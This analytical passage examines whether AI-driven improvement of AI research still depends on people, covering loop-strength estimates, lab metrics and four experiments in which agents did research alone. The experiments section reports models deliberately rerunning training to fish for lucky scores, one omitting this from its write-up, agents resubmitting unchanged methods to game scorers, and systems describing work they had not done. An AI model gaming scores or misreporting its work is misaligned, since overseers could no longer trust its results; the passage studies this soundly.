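They also suggest ways to find out whether computing power or human labour limits progress more. A laboratory could give randomly chosen teams different amounts of each, which would be expensive. The experiment would cost less if it varied AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both, but their answers would be opinions, with the same weakness as self-reported uplift.

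A test of AI working alone could measure its returns on real training problems. A METR test on speeding up the training of a small model shows roughly what this might look like. People needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1 per cent of speed-up. AI agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. A laboratory could publish the same comparison for its own models, with a third curve for people and agents working together.

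Companies have reasons not to publish such details. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in METR's assessment by saying the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a strong reason to withhold a description of a new training method, but it seems a weaker reason to withhold the percentage of a budget spent on salaries.

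### What a doubling of the pace can show

METR put Anthropic's speed-up since October 2025 at 1.9 times on the company's own version of the ECI, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. These estimates do not, on their own, show that the loop has passed the threshold.

AI can speed up progress even if the loop's strength is well below the threshold of 1. Suppose more chips raise capability by one ECI point, and the loop has a strength of 0.56. The research which that point makes possible eventually adds another 0.56 points, those add 0.31, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3 points. So in this model, progress would eventually be about 2.3 times as fast as it would be without AI's help, as long as outside inputs kept growing at their old rate. The pace would then level off.

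Working backwards from a pace 1.9 times the old one gives a loop strength of about 0.47, and the confidence interval gives a range of 0.33 to 0.64. These figures assume that AI's contribution was negligible before October 2025 and that the pace has already settled. If the pace is still rising, the loop is stronger than these figures and may be above the threshold of 1. The test is therefore whether the pace keeps rising. If staff and computing power grow steadily, a loop of strength 0.5 would leave the pace at about twice the old rate, while a loop above 1 would keep increasing it.

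Outside inputs may not have been steady. METR was confident that training compute had not begun to grow faster. But critics cited in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, suspect that Anthropic's progress comes from even faster growth in spending on computing power. Both could be right, because that money also pays for experiments and for running the models. METR warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. It also included unreleased models, and an earlier estimate without the newest of them was 1.7.

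### Naam's wider gap

In September 2026 the futurist and science fiction author Ramez Naam estimated that the loop would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger" to sustain itself. On Cunningham and colleagues' scale, where a loop sustains itself at 1, that implies a strength of 0.1 to 0.2. They estimate 0.56, so the loop would have to be only 1.8 times stronger. Working backwards through their formula shows which assumptions would be enough to produce Naam's estimate, but not whether he made them.

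If AI had made research between 1.3 and 1.6 times as productive over the 16 points, instead of four times, the gap would be between 10- and 5-fold. An uplift of that size is plausible, since technical workers in another METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

Allowing for the cost of chips would have the same effect. If people account for a third of research spending, as in the example above, a fourfold uplift leaves a gap of 5.3 and a twofold uplift a gap of 10.7, which is almost exactly Naam's range. Cunningham and colleagues mention that uplift on human tasks overstates the effect on research, but they leave the fourfold figure uncorrected. No correction was needed, because the figure already fell short of the threshold.

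In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam emphasizes diminishing returns, arguing that they weaken the loop at every step and would remain even if AI did all the research. But they could hardly explain the gap by themselves. For them to do so with a fourfold uplift, the return to research would have to be between 0.18 and 0.36. If research effort triples every year, algorithmic efficiency would then be growing only 1.2- to 1.5-fold a year. The lowest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list is 1.5-fold, and it applies to small models. The same study found 2.5-fold for the largest models.

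So the disagreement is mainly about how much AI has sped up research as a whole. If algorithmic efficiency is only tripling each year, I would put the loop's strength closer to Naam's range than to 0.56, because the correction for chips is hard to avoid. If efficiency is growing tenfold each year, the corrected fourfold uplift gives a strength of 0.39 and a gap of 2.5.

Naam's best-known evidence shows how often AI agents need people, but not how much faster those people work. Without help, OpenAI's agents completed 86 per cent of research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, and their success rate fell to 80 per cent at a task length of roughly 15 minutes. Someone who has to help an agent every 15 minutes may still finish four days' work in one day.

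According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, another of his premises was that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating. METR's assessment two months later is evidence against that premise, at least for Anthropic.

### Grading *AI 2027* by its pace

The AI Futures Project has tested its scenario in a simpler way, by comparing AI's actual progress with the progress *AI 2027* forecast. It found that progress in 2025 was about 65 per cent as fast as forecast. The figure was about 75 per cent in a later grading. The scenario's superhuman coder was due 23 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the forecast pace, it would arrive after 35 months, in March 2028. At 75 per cent, it would arrive in about November 2027.

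Such a grade depends on what one measures. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judges METR's finding of a doubled pace to be several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Naam finds reality far behind it. By his reading, the scenario implied that by July 2026 AI would succeed at 80 per cent of tasks that take a person about 11 hours, 44 times OpenAI's figure of a quarter of an hour. He admits that the tasks are not comparable, since the forecast concerned tidy benchmark problems. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reports that OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the scenario suggests. That comparison is more informative, because a constant difference in difficulty between the two kinds of task would not affect the growth rate.

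Even if everyone agreed on the pace, that would not test the scenario's explanation of how superintelligence comes about. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's co-authors, says that AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026, then become good enough at coding in 2027 to boost AI research substantially, which sets off an intelligence explosion. The AI Futures Project graded the forecast for 2025, when the part that makes it distinctive had hardly begun. Someone who thought progress came entirely from more chips and staff could have predicted the same results for that year. If both views gave those results the same probability, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the results favour neither view.

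A slow start doesn't refute the mechanism either, since coding agents might set off the same explosion two years late. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* describes how the AI Futures Project updated its timelines again after METR's assessment. Forecasters can keep moving dates like this indefinitely without changing the explanation behind them.

A better test of the mechanism is whether a superhuman coder makes research five times as fast, as the takeoff forecast behind *AI 2027* estimates. Testers would have to agree in advance on what counts as a superhuman coder, how to measure the speed of research and how to subtract the effect of extra chips and staff. If a laboratory had such a coder for six months and its research went only twice as fast, the mechanism would fail the test, even if the coder had arrived on schedule. If the coder did make research five times as fast, but not until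 2030, the mechanism would pass even though the forecast's dates were wrong.

Neither this test nor the 15 per cent threshold can show whether AI still needs people. A laboratory could pass the threshold by gaining 20 per cent per ECI point while people still chose every experiment. It could also replace all its researchers and still fall short, with a gain of only 5 per cent.

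## Which observations separate autonomous from human-coupled improvement

Outsiders can follow a laboratory's pace of progress more easily than anything else about it, but that pace is very weak evidence of whether the laboratory still needs people.

### What a steep curve leaves open

A chart of algorithmic efficiency cannot distinguish autonomous improvement from human-coupled improvement. Suppose four laboratories each quadruple their efficiency in a year, and their progress curves are identical. The first hired hundreds of researchers, and the second bought enough chips to run far more experiments. The third gave its staff better AI agents, and six people chose what the agents worked on. Only the fourth, which ran without any staff, could have an autonomous loop.

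People have produced curves that steep without much help from AI. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* recounts Dario Amodei's estimate that human-driven research lets a laboratory get about four times as much out of the same computing power each year. In Burtsev's model, too, fast growth does not show whether progress is amplifying itself. An acceleration also would not show that people were no longer involved. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report in May 2026, it objected that the company had overlooked how much research could speed up before AI fully automated it.

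Algorithmic efficiency can rise without a new idea from either humans or AI. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking efficiency but warns that better data or larger training runs can also raise it. It cites a comparison in which the transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM, in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs thirty times larger. A laboratory that had already switched to transformers could therefore record a fourfold efficiency gain relative to the LSTM just by scaling up its training runs.

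Outsiders can also miss a real acceleration. Hyperdimensional compares the public to someone by a road who sees one sports car pass at 200 miles an hour and another at 300, and thinks both look extremely fast. Laboratories also use new models internally before releasing them, so the progress the public sees may lag behind actual progress.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic estimated that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR's later assessment is roughly consistent with this. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of a 1.9-fold speed-up, it has multiplied the pace of research by about 1.7.

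Both estimates concern what would happen with less AI, so they don't show whether improvement could continue without people, as autonomy requires. Even if the estimates show that improvement depends on AI, it may depend on people as well.

### Two likelihood ratios

The share of a laboratory's code that AI writes is weak evidence of whether its improvement is autonomous or human-coupled. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of AI writing at least 80 per cent of the code is 98 per cent if improvement is autonomous and 90 per cent if it is human-coupled. The second figure is high because AI can easily write the code for experiments that people choose. The likelihood ratio is 98/90, or 1.09, so observing that AI writes this much code should raise the estimated probability that improvement is autonomous only from 20 to 21 per cent.

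A low share would have been more informative. With the same numbers, AI would write less than 80 per cent of the code at 2 per cent of autonomous laboratories and 10 per cent of human-coupled ones. That 5 to 1 ratio against autonomy would lower its probability from 20 per cent to about 5 per cent. Passing the 80 per cent mark removes this objection to autonomy but provides almost no evidence for it.

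Suppose the laboratory divides its chips equally between two projects that each build the next model. People lead one project and give no new feedback to the other. Assume, again with invented numbers, that the two models have an 80 per cent chance of turning out equally good if improvement is autonomous and a 5 per cent chance if it is human-coupled. The first figure is below 100 per cent because an unlucky training run might spoil the result. If the models do turn out equally good, the likelihood ratio is 16, which raises a 20 per cent chance of autonomy to 80 per cent. If the model built without new feedback is clearly worse, the chance falls to about 5 per cent.

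The 5 per cent figure may be too low, because a human-coupled loop might keep up for one generation on old guidance. The laboratory with a frozen reward model, for example, ran into trouble only in its fourth generation. If the chance of keeping up this way were 30 per cent, the ratio would drop to 2.7 and the probability of autonomy would rise only to 40 per cent. A longer trial would help. If a human-coupled loop had a 3 per cent chance of keeping up for three generations, and an autonomous one had an 80 per cent chance in each generation (51 per cent for all three), then keeping up for all three would favour autonomy by 17 to 1.

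Many weak observations cannot replace such a trial. Ten independent observations, each with a ratio of 1.09, would give a combined ratio of about 2.3. But the share of code written by AI, the lines of code per engineer and the number of agents at work all rise when a laboratory gets a better coding model, so together they provide little more evidence than one observation.

### How much of the work AI does

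Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The company counts lines merged into production that it can attribute to Claude. It regards the figure as conservative, because its software misses some of Claude's lines and the lines not credited to Claude include files that other programs generated. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90 per cent or more when scripts and experimental code are included. OpenAI and Google also report that AI writes at least 75 per cent of their new code, as Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) note in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*.

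Lines of code vary enormously in importance. A routine test file might have 400 lines, while a researcher might change the course of a training run by editing one number.

Anthropic's figure for research is more relevant to the question. The company rated its AI research and development on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where no person is involved. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5, so at least 64 per cent was at AL3, where people still direct AI closely.

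Under the definition of "leads" that Bodkin and colleagues quote, the person "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs". A task can therefore count as led by Claude even if it would have failed without the person's corrections, so improvement could still be human-coupled even if the share led by Claude reached 100 per cent. Anthropic also based its ratings on Slack messages and other work records, which would miss spoken feedback, such as a researcher telling a colleague in person that an experiment was pointless.

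Work at AL5 would be better evidence, because the AI would have to find a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use. But the share of tasks AI does at this level depends on which tasks are on the list. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes an "expanding pie", in which progress keeps requiring new kinds of human contribution as AI takes over the old ones. Suppose AI did all twenty of a laboratory's 2026 tasks unaided by 2029, but its researchers had moved on to five tasks that did not exist in 2026. An index based on the old list would stand at 100 per cent even if research would stop without the researchers.

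### Where people step in

How often people intervene in AI's work does not show how much the interventions matter. OpenAI found that people intervened in over half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, but typing "yes, carry on" counts as an intervention, and so does rescuing a project that was about to fail. Bodkin and colleagues add that the rate does not distinguish people who understand the code from people who see a wrong result and ask the agent to try again.

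Anthropic reported a success rate of 76 per cent on its most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another Claude model counted a task as a success if Claude clearly finished it without needing corrections. That rate is impressive for a single task, but if a project consisted of ten such tasks with independent results, only about 6 per cent of projects would finish without a correction or failure. Staff also choose which tasks to delegate, and they may hand over harder ones as Claude improves. The intervention rate could then stay the same even though Claude needed less help with any given task.

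The rate of human intervention can also fall because people have stopped checking the work. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that he barely looked at raw code any more. They also examined leading open-source AI projects and found that code output had risen while reviewers wrote fewer comments per line. If reviewers are overwhelmed, interventions become rarer whether improvement is autonomous or human-coupled, and any damage appears later.

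It would therefore help to know how good the unreviewed work is. Chan and colleagues suggest recording the defects in AI's output by how much human review it received. If unreviewed work turned out as well as reviewed work, that would be evidence for autonomous improvement, provided staff had not just skipped review for the easy changes. In a related analysis, Anthropic found that an automated Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Existing checks had missed all of these bugs, so the reviewer would have been useful. But the sample excludes the bugs that people did catch, so it cannot show how many of those Claude would have missed.

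Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment on research judgement in which AI systems predicted which of two ideas would do better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than human experts. The systems were given both ideas, so the experiment did not test whether they could come up with ideas themselves.

Anthropic picked 129 moments from its own research sessions at which a researcher took an unhelpful detour, showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, compared each answer with the researcher's choice. It preferred the answers of Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, 51 per cent of the time, and those of Claude Mythos Preview, tested in April 2026, 64 per cent of the time. On 127 other moments, where the researcher's next move was already strong, it preferred the models' answers only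 about 20 per cent of the time.

The 20 per cent figure matters more here, because improvement needs people if AI can't match their best decisions. If both rates hold for Mythos Preview, it would beat researchers in half of all decisions only if they were on a detour 68 per cent of the time, which seems high even for research.

If AI made worse decisions than people, that would not prove it needs them. It might keep up anyway if it can try ten mediocre ideas in the time a person takes to try one good one. The quality of AI's decisions is good evidence only when combined with a measure of how much a bad decision slows progress.

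### Time, staff and data

A development cycle cannot be shorter than the human review it includes, so a laboratory that produced a better model every day for a month would provide strong evidence that it did not need lengthy review. A six-month cycle would be much less informative, because training runs are slow with or without people. Outsiders would also need to know when a laboratory finished each model, since it may delay the release for other reasons.

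Anthropic says that human code review has become a bottleneck as Claude writes more code. This shows that reviews slow research down, but to learn whether they are necessary, the company would have to drop them and see whether its models got worse.

Another possible indicator is how much one more researcher would speed up research. In an autonomous loop, an extra researcher would make no difference. But a laboratory with 500 researchers might also gain nothing from one more and still depend entirely on its best six, so a test would have to measure what those six add as well as what a newcomer adds.

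Staff numbers are a poor substitute for such a test. Laboratories have been hiring quickly, which is consistent with needing people, but a company that expected to automate everything next year might also hire for this year's work. Chan and colleagues warn that the number of researchers could stay high or even rise until automation is complete, because AI makes each person more productive and people may remain the bottleneck for research direction. Toner and colleagues would look at who gets hired. A laboratory that dismissed junior engineers and recruited research scientists would presumably expect AI to take over engineering soon, but not the choice of ideas.

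An autonomous loop could also keep improving without new human-made training data, whereas a loop that is human-coupled through data would slow down once the supply stopped. Cunningham and colleagues want laboratories to publish their spending on data, among other figures, and neither prediction can be tested without it. AI already does some of the data work. Toner and colleagues report that language models now filter training data and grade solutions on a massive scale. One workshop participant, from a leading AI company, had used AI tools to generate around a thousand environments for future models to practise in.

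A laboratory with a data budget of zero may still be using new human feedback, because its customers can supply it for free when they reject an answer and explain what was wrong, and the laboratory trains on the conversation. A large budget can also be misleading. A company might pay thousands of people to check that its chatbot is polite in Portuguese, which has nothing to do with whether its models can do AI research.

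### Present but perhaps not needed

Most of these indicators share the weakness that people may be present without being needed. Cunningham and colleagues define AI research as automatable when AI can autonomously make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers, at the same cost. They add that people could still have jobs in automatable research because of regulation or because laboratories are slow to change.

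Laboratories may also keep people involved out of caution. Bodkin and colleagues quote a 2024 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety that no AI system should improve itself without "explicit human approval and assistance". A laboratory that followed this rule would involve people in every generation, however capable its AI was. According to the think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. They also claimed that their companies were close to fully automating this research. If they are right and get what they asked for, people may stay in the loop after AI has stopped needing them.

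The presence of researchers in a laboratory is therefore very weak evidence that its AI still needs them. Suppose that every human-coupled laboratory keeps its researchers, and that 95 per cent of autonomous ones (another invented figure) also do, for one of the reasons above. The likelihood ratio in favour of human coupling is then about 1.05.

Counting how often the researchers change something is more informative, though people who rarely intervene may still be essential. Mint reports that Anthropic's automatic monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week for further automated checks, and that about 50 of the most serious cases reach a person. This is a safety system, so the figures don't measure whether research needs people, but they do show how small a sample people may see. One of those 50 cases could still reveal a fault that would otherwise have ruined the next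 model.

A loop isn't necessarily autonomous just because people no longer do a particular task. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that reduced one kind of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years. Someone was still overseeing the work, even though nobody had to write the fixes.

Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, has described steps by which companies adopt AI, and he placed Anthropic at step three and heading for step four. Bodkin and colleagues quote his description of step four, at which "the loop is fully closed" and Claude starts most of the agents, while people still "steer by intent and monitor by exception". If progress would slow without their steering, the loop is human-coupled, even though Cherny calls it closed.

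Another test is whether the people in charge understand what their AI is doing. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, in which researchers explain a piece of work to independent auditors without help from AI. They want laboratories to stop developing anything that nobody responsible can explain. The audits would also help show how much humans contribute, because a person who cannot explain a change probably did not supply the judgement that made it work. If researchers repeatedly failed these audits while progress continued at the same pace, they could hardly be contributing much beyond the choice of goals.

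### What laboratories could record

Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics for following the automation of AI research and its effects on progress and oversight:

- Five come from experiments: AI's scores on research tasks; how AI working alone compares with people and with mixed teams; whether a laboratory's safeguards catch an AI told to sabotage research; tests for misaligned behaviour, such as cheating or deception; and gains in computing efficiency.
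- Two come from staff surveys: how much AI helps, and what part it plays in high-stakes decisions.
- Three come from daily operations: how researchers spend their time, how many defects AI's work contains, and how often AI has tried to subvert real research.
- Four come from company records: the number and performance of researchers, the uses of computing power, its share of research spending, and what AI may do without human approval.

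Comparing teams is the most useful of these for deciding whether research needs people. If AI alone did as well as people and AI together, people would be adding nothing on those tasks. If the mixed teams did better, that result alone wouldn't show whether people added judgement by redirecting the AI or labour by doing half the tasks themselves. Benchmark tasks are also better defined than real research, where the goal may be unclear for months.

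I would also want to see the survey of high-stakes decisions, which would cover, for example, whether managers launched a training run on AI's recommendation without significantly changing it. Chan and colleagues warn that staff might understate AI's role to protect their reputations. Software that tracks researchers' time cannot record an idea someone has on a Sunday walk. A list of what AI may do without approval records the laboratory's policy, so it could get longer just because managers had become bolder.

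Bodkin and colleagues object that these metrics lag behind events and that no value marks the point where automation becomes excessive. Both problems also apply to using the metrics to detect autonomy. The metrics alone do not show whether AI that does 95 per cent of a laboratory's work could do the other 5 per cent.

Toner and colleagues sort their indicators into three groups. The first covers broad abilities that AI would need, such as completing long tasks, coping with messy ones and learning as it goes. The second consists of benchmarks for AI research, ordered by level from engineering through running experiments to having ideas and setting strategy. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels, where people seem hardest to replace. They suggest measuring how quickly AI advances through the lower levels, because data on the upper ones may arrive only shortly before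 full automation. The third group covers what happens inside companies, where the evidence reflects real use but tends to arrive late.

Two of the company indicators directly concern who supplies the judgement. The first is how much computing power goes to experiments designed mainly by AI, compared with those designed mainly by people. Managers are unlikely to spend millions of dollars on AI's ideas unless they trust them. The second is the fraction of improvements for which AI would deserve to be first author. OpenAI's own researchers say that fraction was zero for the central ideas in GPT-6 Astra's pretraining.

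Sarma and colleagues found in October 2026 that no laboratory systematically reports how much computing power AI-directed experiments use or how far improvements can be traced to AI's ideas. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to its employees'. These evaluators could collect such figures. Even good figures might not settle the argument, since Toner and colleagues found that people with opposed expectations could often explain away the same evidence.

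The table sets out what one would expect to see in each case.

| Observation | If improvement is autonomous | If improvement is human-coupled | Value as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | Very high | Probably very high too | Almost none, unless the share is low |
| Share of research led by AI | Very high, with no corrections needed | Possibly very high, with corrections that matter | Low at AL4, better at AL5 |
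| Human intervention in long tasks | Rare or without effect on results | Still affects results | Low if one only counts interventions |
| Quality of AI's research decisions | Good enough to keep up the pace | Too poor in some decisions that matter | Moderate |
| Length of the development cycle | Can become too short for human review | Limited by the time people take | High if the cycle is very short, otherwise low |
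| Value of one more researcher | None, and the best researchers add nothing either | The best researchers still raise the pace | High if measured, low if inferred from staff numbers |
| Spending on human-made data | Could stop without loss | May have to continue | Low without knowing what the data are for |
| Withdrawal of human review | No loss of pace over several generations | Progress slows or stops if review was the contribution it needed | High |

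Withdrawing human review is the best test in the table because it creates the situation the definitions describe. But if people still choose the goals and supply new data, success would show only that the loop can work without their review. Shadow evaluations, which compare research done by AI with research done by people, come closer to a full test than any figure laboratories now publish.

Ordinary staff absences might provide some evidence. If a laboratory's agents made as much progress over the Christmas holidays as in a normal fortnight, that would count slightly in favour of autonomy. The evidence would be stronger if staff had not left the agents a list of things to try.

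## Experiments that take people out of the research loop

As far as outsiders know, no laboratory has sent its researchers away for a year to see whether its models kept improving. But between June and October 2026, four teams published smaller experiments in which AI agents did a piece of AI research with little or no human help. The agents did well in two and badly in the other two.

### Where the agents failed

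Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 the main questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One question was whether a language model's "persona" can be split into separate traits and adjusted by changing the model's weights. The other was how to build an alarm that goes off when a model for tables of data becomes less accurate because the data have changed. Claude had six days for each question, $3,000 for its own running costs and extra credits for GPUs, the chips that run experiments. The original papers' authors then graded the results on the conference's scale of 1 to 6, giving one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

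The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed almost every technical fault themselves, although nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that they would get stuck. The authors also found the agents' opening ideas similar to their own. But the agents showed poor judgement once results came in. On the first question, the agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five, when one method gave some encouraging results. On the second, it tried six approaches, dropped them all within fourteen hours and then argued that no alarm of this kind could work. An AI reviewer of the drafts found many of the faults that the human experts later found and never recommended acceptance, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

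Two cases cannot show how often agents fail at such work. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers. Nobody asked a person to answer either question in six days, so the experiment doesn't show that a researcher would have done better in that time. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. When they repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own coding software, the new agent made many of the same mistakes, although it spent its whole budget in just over two days. That makes it less likely that one model or one set of tools caused the mistakes.

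Epoch AI's InnovationEval had a clearer standard of success. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 GPU-hours, but no internet access, to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Epoch compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recently published technique that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's improvement. But Sol's method made training much slower. At equal training time the figure was 15 per cent, and even that improvement seems to have come from copying older methods.

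Fable 5 achieved no improvement. Kirgis and colleagues mention that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, which may be part of the reason.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until one scored well by chance. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol didn't mention its reruns in its write-up. Epoch's researchers caught this because they checked every claim. In a loop without people, the next generation might have built on the inflated results.

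### Where the agents did well

Claude Opus 4.8, the model whose two papers the experts rejected, did far better at a different kind of research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used it to train ten unwanted behaviours out of small language models, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards). For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, wrote a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and received a score based on three to five benchmarks. It then tried again, with access to the other agents' code and results.

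For all ten habits, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. For seven of the habits, the team had collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

The comparison gives the agents an advantage, because the researchers had up to eight hours to develop a method but could not test and revise it, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts. For three of the seven habits, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities, perhaps as expected of first drafts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner don't treat the result as a direct contest, but they point out that an agent costs about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, so it is affordable to have agents try many ideas that fail.

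The other success is *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026), the system that finished 0.01 points behind the best human entry in a public reasoning contest. It started from human-written code that scored 0.80 on the contest's leaderboard, and four rounds raised the score to 0.82, 0.84, 0.85 and 0.86. In each round, eight copies of an agent began from the same code. One repeated the standard training to show how much scores varied by luck, and the others each tried a different change. Another agent compared the results and rewrote the instructions for the next round.

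The system stopped trying to raise its internal score after that score jumped from 0.84 to 0.93 in the third round, and Shi and colleagues present this as a discovery. It is an impressive decision, but people had given the system a permanent rule that the leaderboard outranked the internal score. The leaderboard both guided the search and supplied the final result, so some of the gain might not carry over to new puzzles. The result also comes from a single campaign that nobody has repeated.

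### Is automatic checking the dividing line?

In both successful experiments, a program could score each attempt, and the agents could use the score to choose their next one. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, no program could check whether the agents had answered their question. These results suggest, but do not establish, that AI can do research without people wherever a machine can check the result.

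Epoch's test doesn't fit that rule, because a program scored those attempts too. One difference is that Epoch wanted something new that was as good as a finished, published technique, whereas A-Evolve-Training's early gains came from adjusting known settings, and the agents that cured bad habits began with a survey of published methods. Another difference is how well the score was protected. Some agents in Chen, Wen and Kirchner's experiment also resubmitted unchanged methods in the hope of a lucky score, but the team monitored all 1,601 runs and excluded the 2.4 per cent that involved cheating. So a score seems to be necessary at present, but it isn't enough if the agents have to invent a method or can fool the scorer.

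The four experiments compared here had different tasks and standards. A cleaner test would give the same agents the same question, once with a score and once without.

If automatic checking matters this much, people may be contributing mostly through the checks. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's team chose the ten habits and validated the benchmarks. The choice of benchmarks mattered, because the team found that training against only one produced methods that did not work elsewhere. The agents would need new feedback of this kind only if they mastered the benchmarks and could not write harder ones themselves.

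The failures look more like current weaknesses in the agents than evidence of a lasting need for people. Better training might fix an agent that abandons an idea after one tiny experiment or forgets that it has four days left. The AI reviewers give some reason to expect this, since they raised many of the experts' objections. Kirgis and colleagues think a reliable AI judge of research could drive quick progress, because developers could train agents to satisfy it. However, both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as perceptive. The AI reviewers need to be tested on good papers as well. If they can't tell good papers from bad ones, people will still be needed as judges until somebody finds another training signal. That could take a long time, but it wouldn't prove that only people can judge research.

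A lack of human ideas does not fully explain the agents' shortcomings. Chen, Wen and Kirchner started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The human ideas did not improve the results, though agents in both groups had read the same papers by people. Epoch ran a similar test, giving Fable 5 the text of the SDPO paper. It also tested GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which had apparently memorised details of the paper in training. None of the three matched SDPO's published score. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both still bottlenecks.

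### The reply that models improve quickly

Any of these failures may be out of date within months. OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents' unaided success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, quotes a rise from 9.9 to 23.2 per cent in about six months on PostTrainBench, the test of training small models. At that rate, agents would match the human experts in slightly over a year.

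Researchers at OpenAI still think they are better than AI at picking promising ideas, but one of them was not at all sure this would last long, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

Newer models still fall short on open problems, though. Inc. Russia reports that Carnegie Mellon University gave nine AI systems fifteen unsolved problems in fields such as plasma physics and materials science. None of the 135 resulting papers met all the conditions set by the scientists who supplied the problems, and 114 failed a check for scientific integrity, mostly because the systems described work they had not done. GPT-6 Astra produced 11 papers without integrity violations and GPT-5.6 Sol produced 6, but Astra was also the judge, so the difference may overstate the progress between them. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that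 when Epoch tested Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch's own work in November, neither met the standard it expects of an employee.

The reply is a strong argument against treating the July rejections as proof that AI will always need human feedback, but it doesn't show that the need has ended or when it will end. The most useful evidence would come from repeating this kind of test every few months with new unpublished papers. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat theirs with newer models.

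### Why one generation cannot test recursion

None of these four experiments would have shown recursive self-improvement even if the agents had succeeded everywhere, because that requires the improved model to help make the next one. A-Evolve-Training's rounds all started from the same base model and human-written code, and the winning model did none of the later research. The system kept only its revised instructions and a list of dead ends, so its four rounds were four attempts at the same step.

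Shi and colleagues started afresh because, in an earlier version, specialised agents had built on one another's half-finished work, and unnoticed variation had accumulated until nobody could tell which change had helped. A recursive process has to build on its own products, so it would have to solve this problem instead of starting afresh.

In one trial, Chen, Wen and Kirchner went a little further and had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After only about 2,400 training examples, that version came close to the released model's scores on the ten habits. But the trial covered only one step of a model training another, whereas recursive self-improvement would take a series of them, and the scores measured good behaviour rather than research skill.

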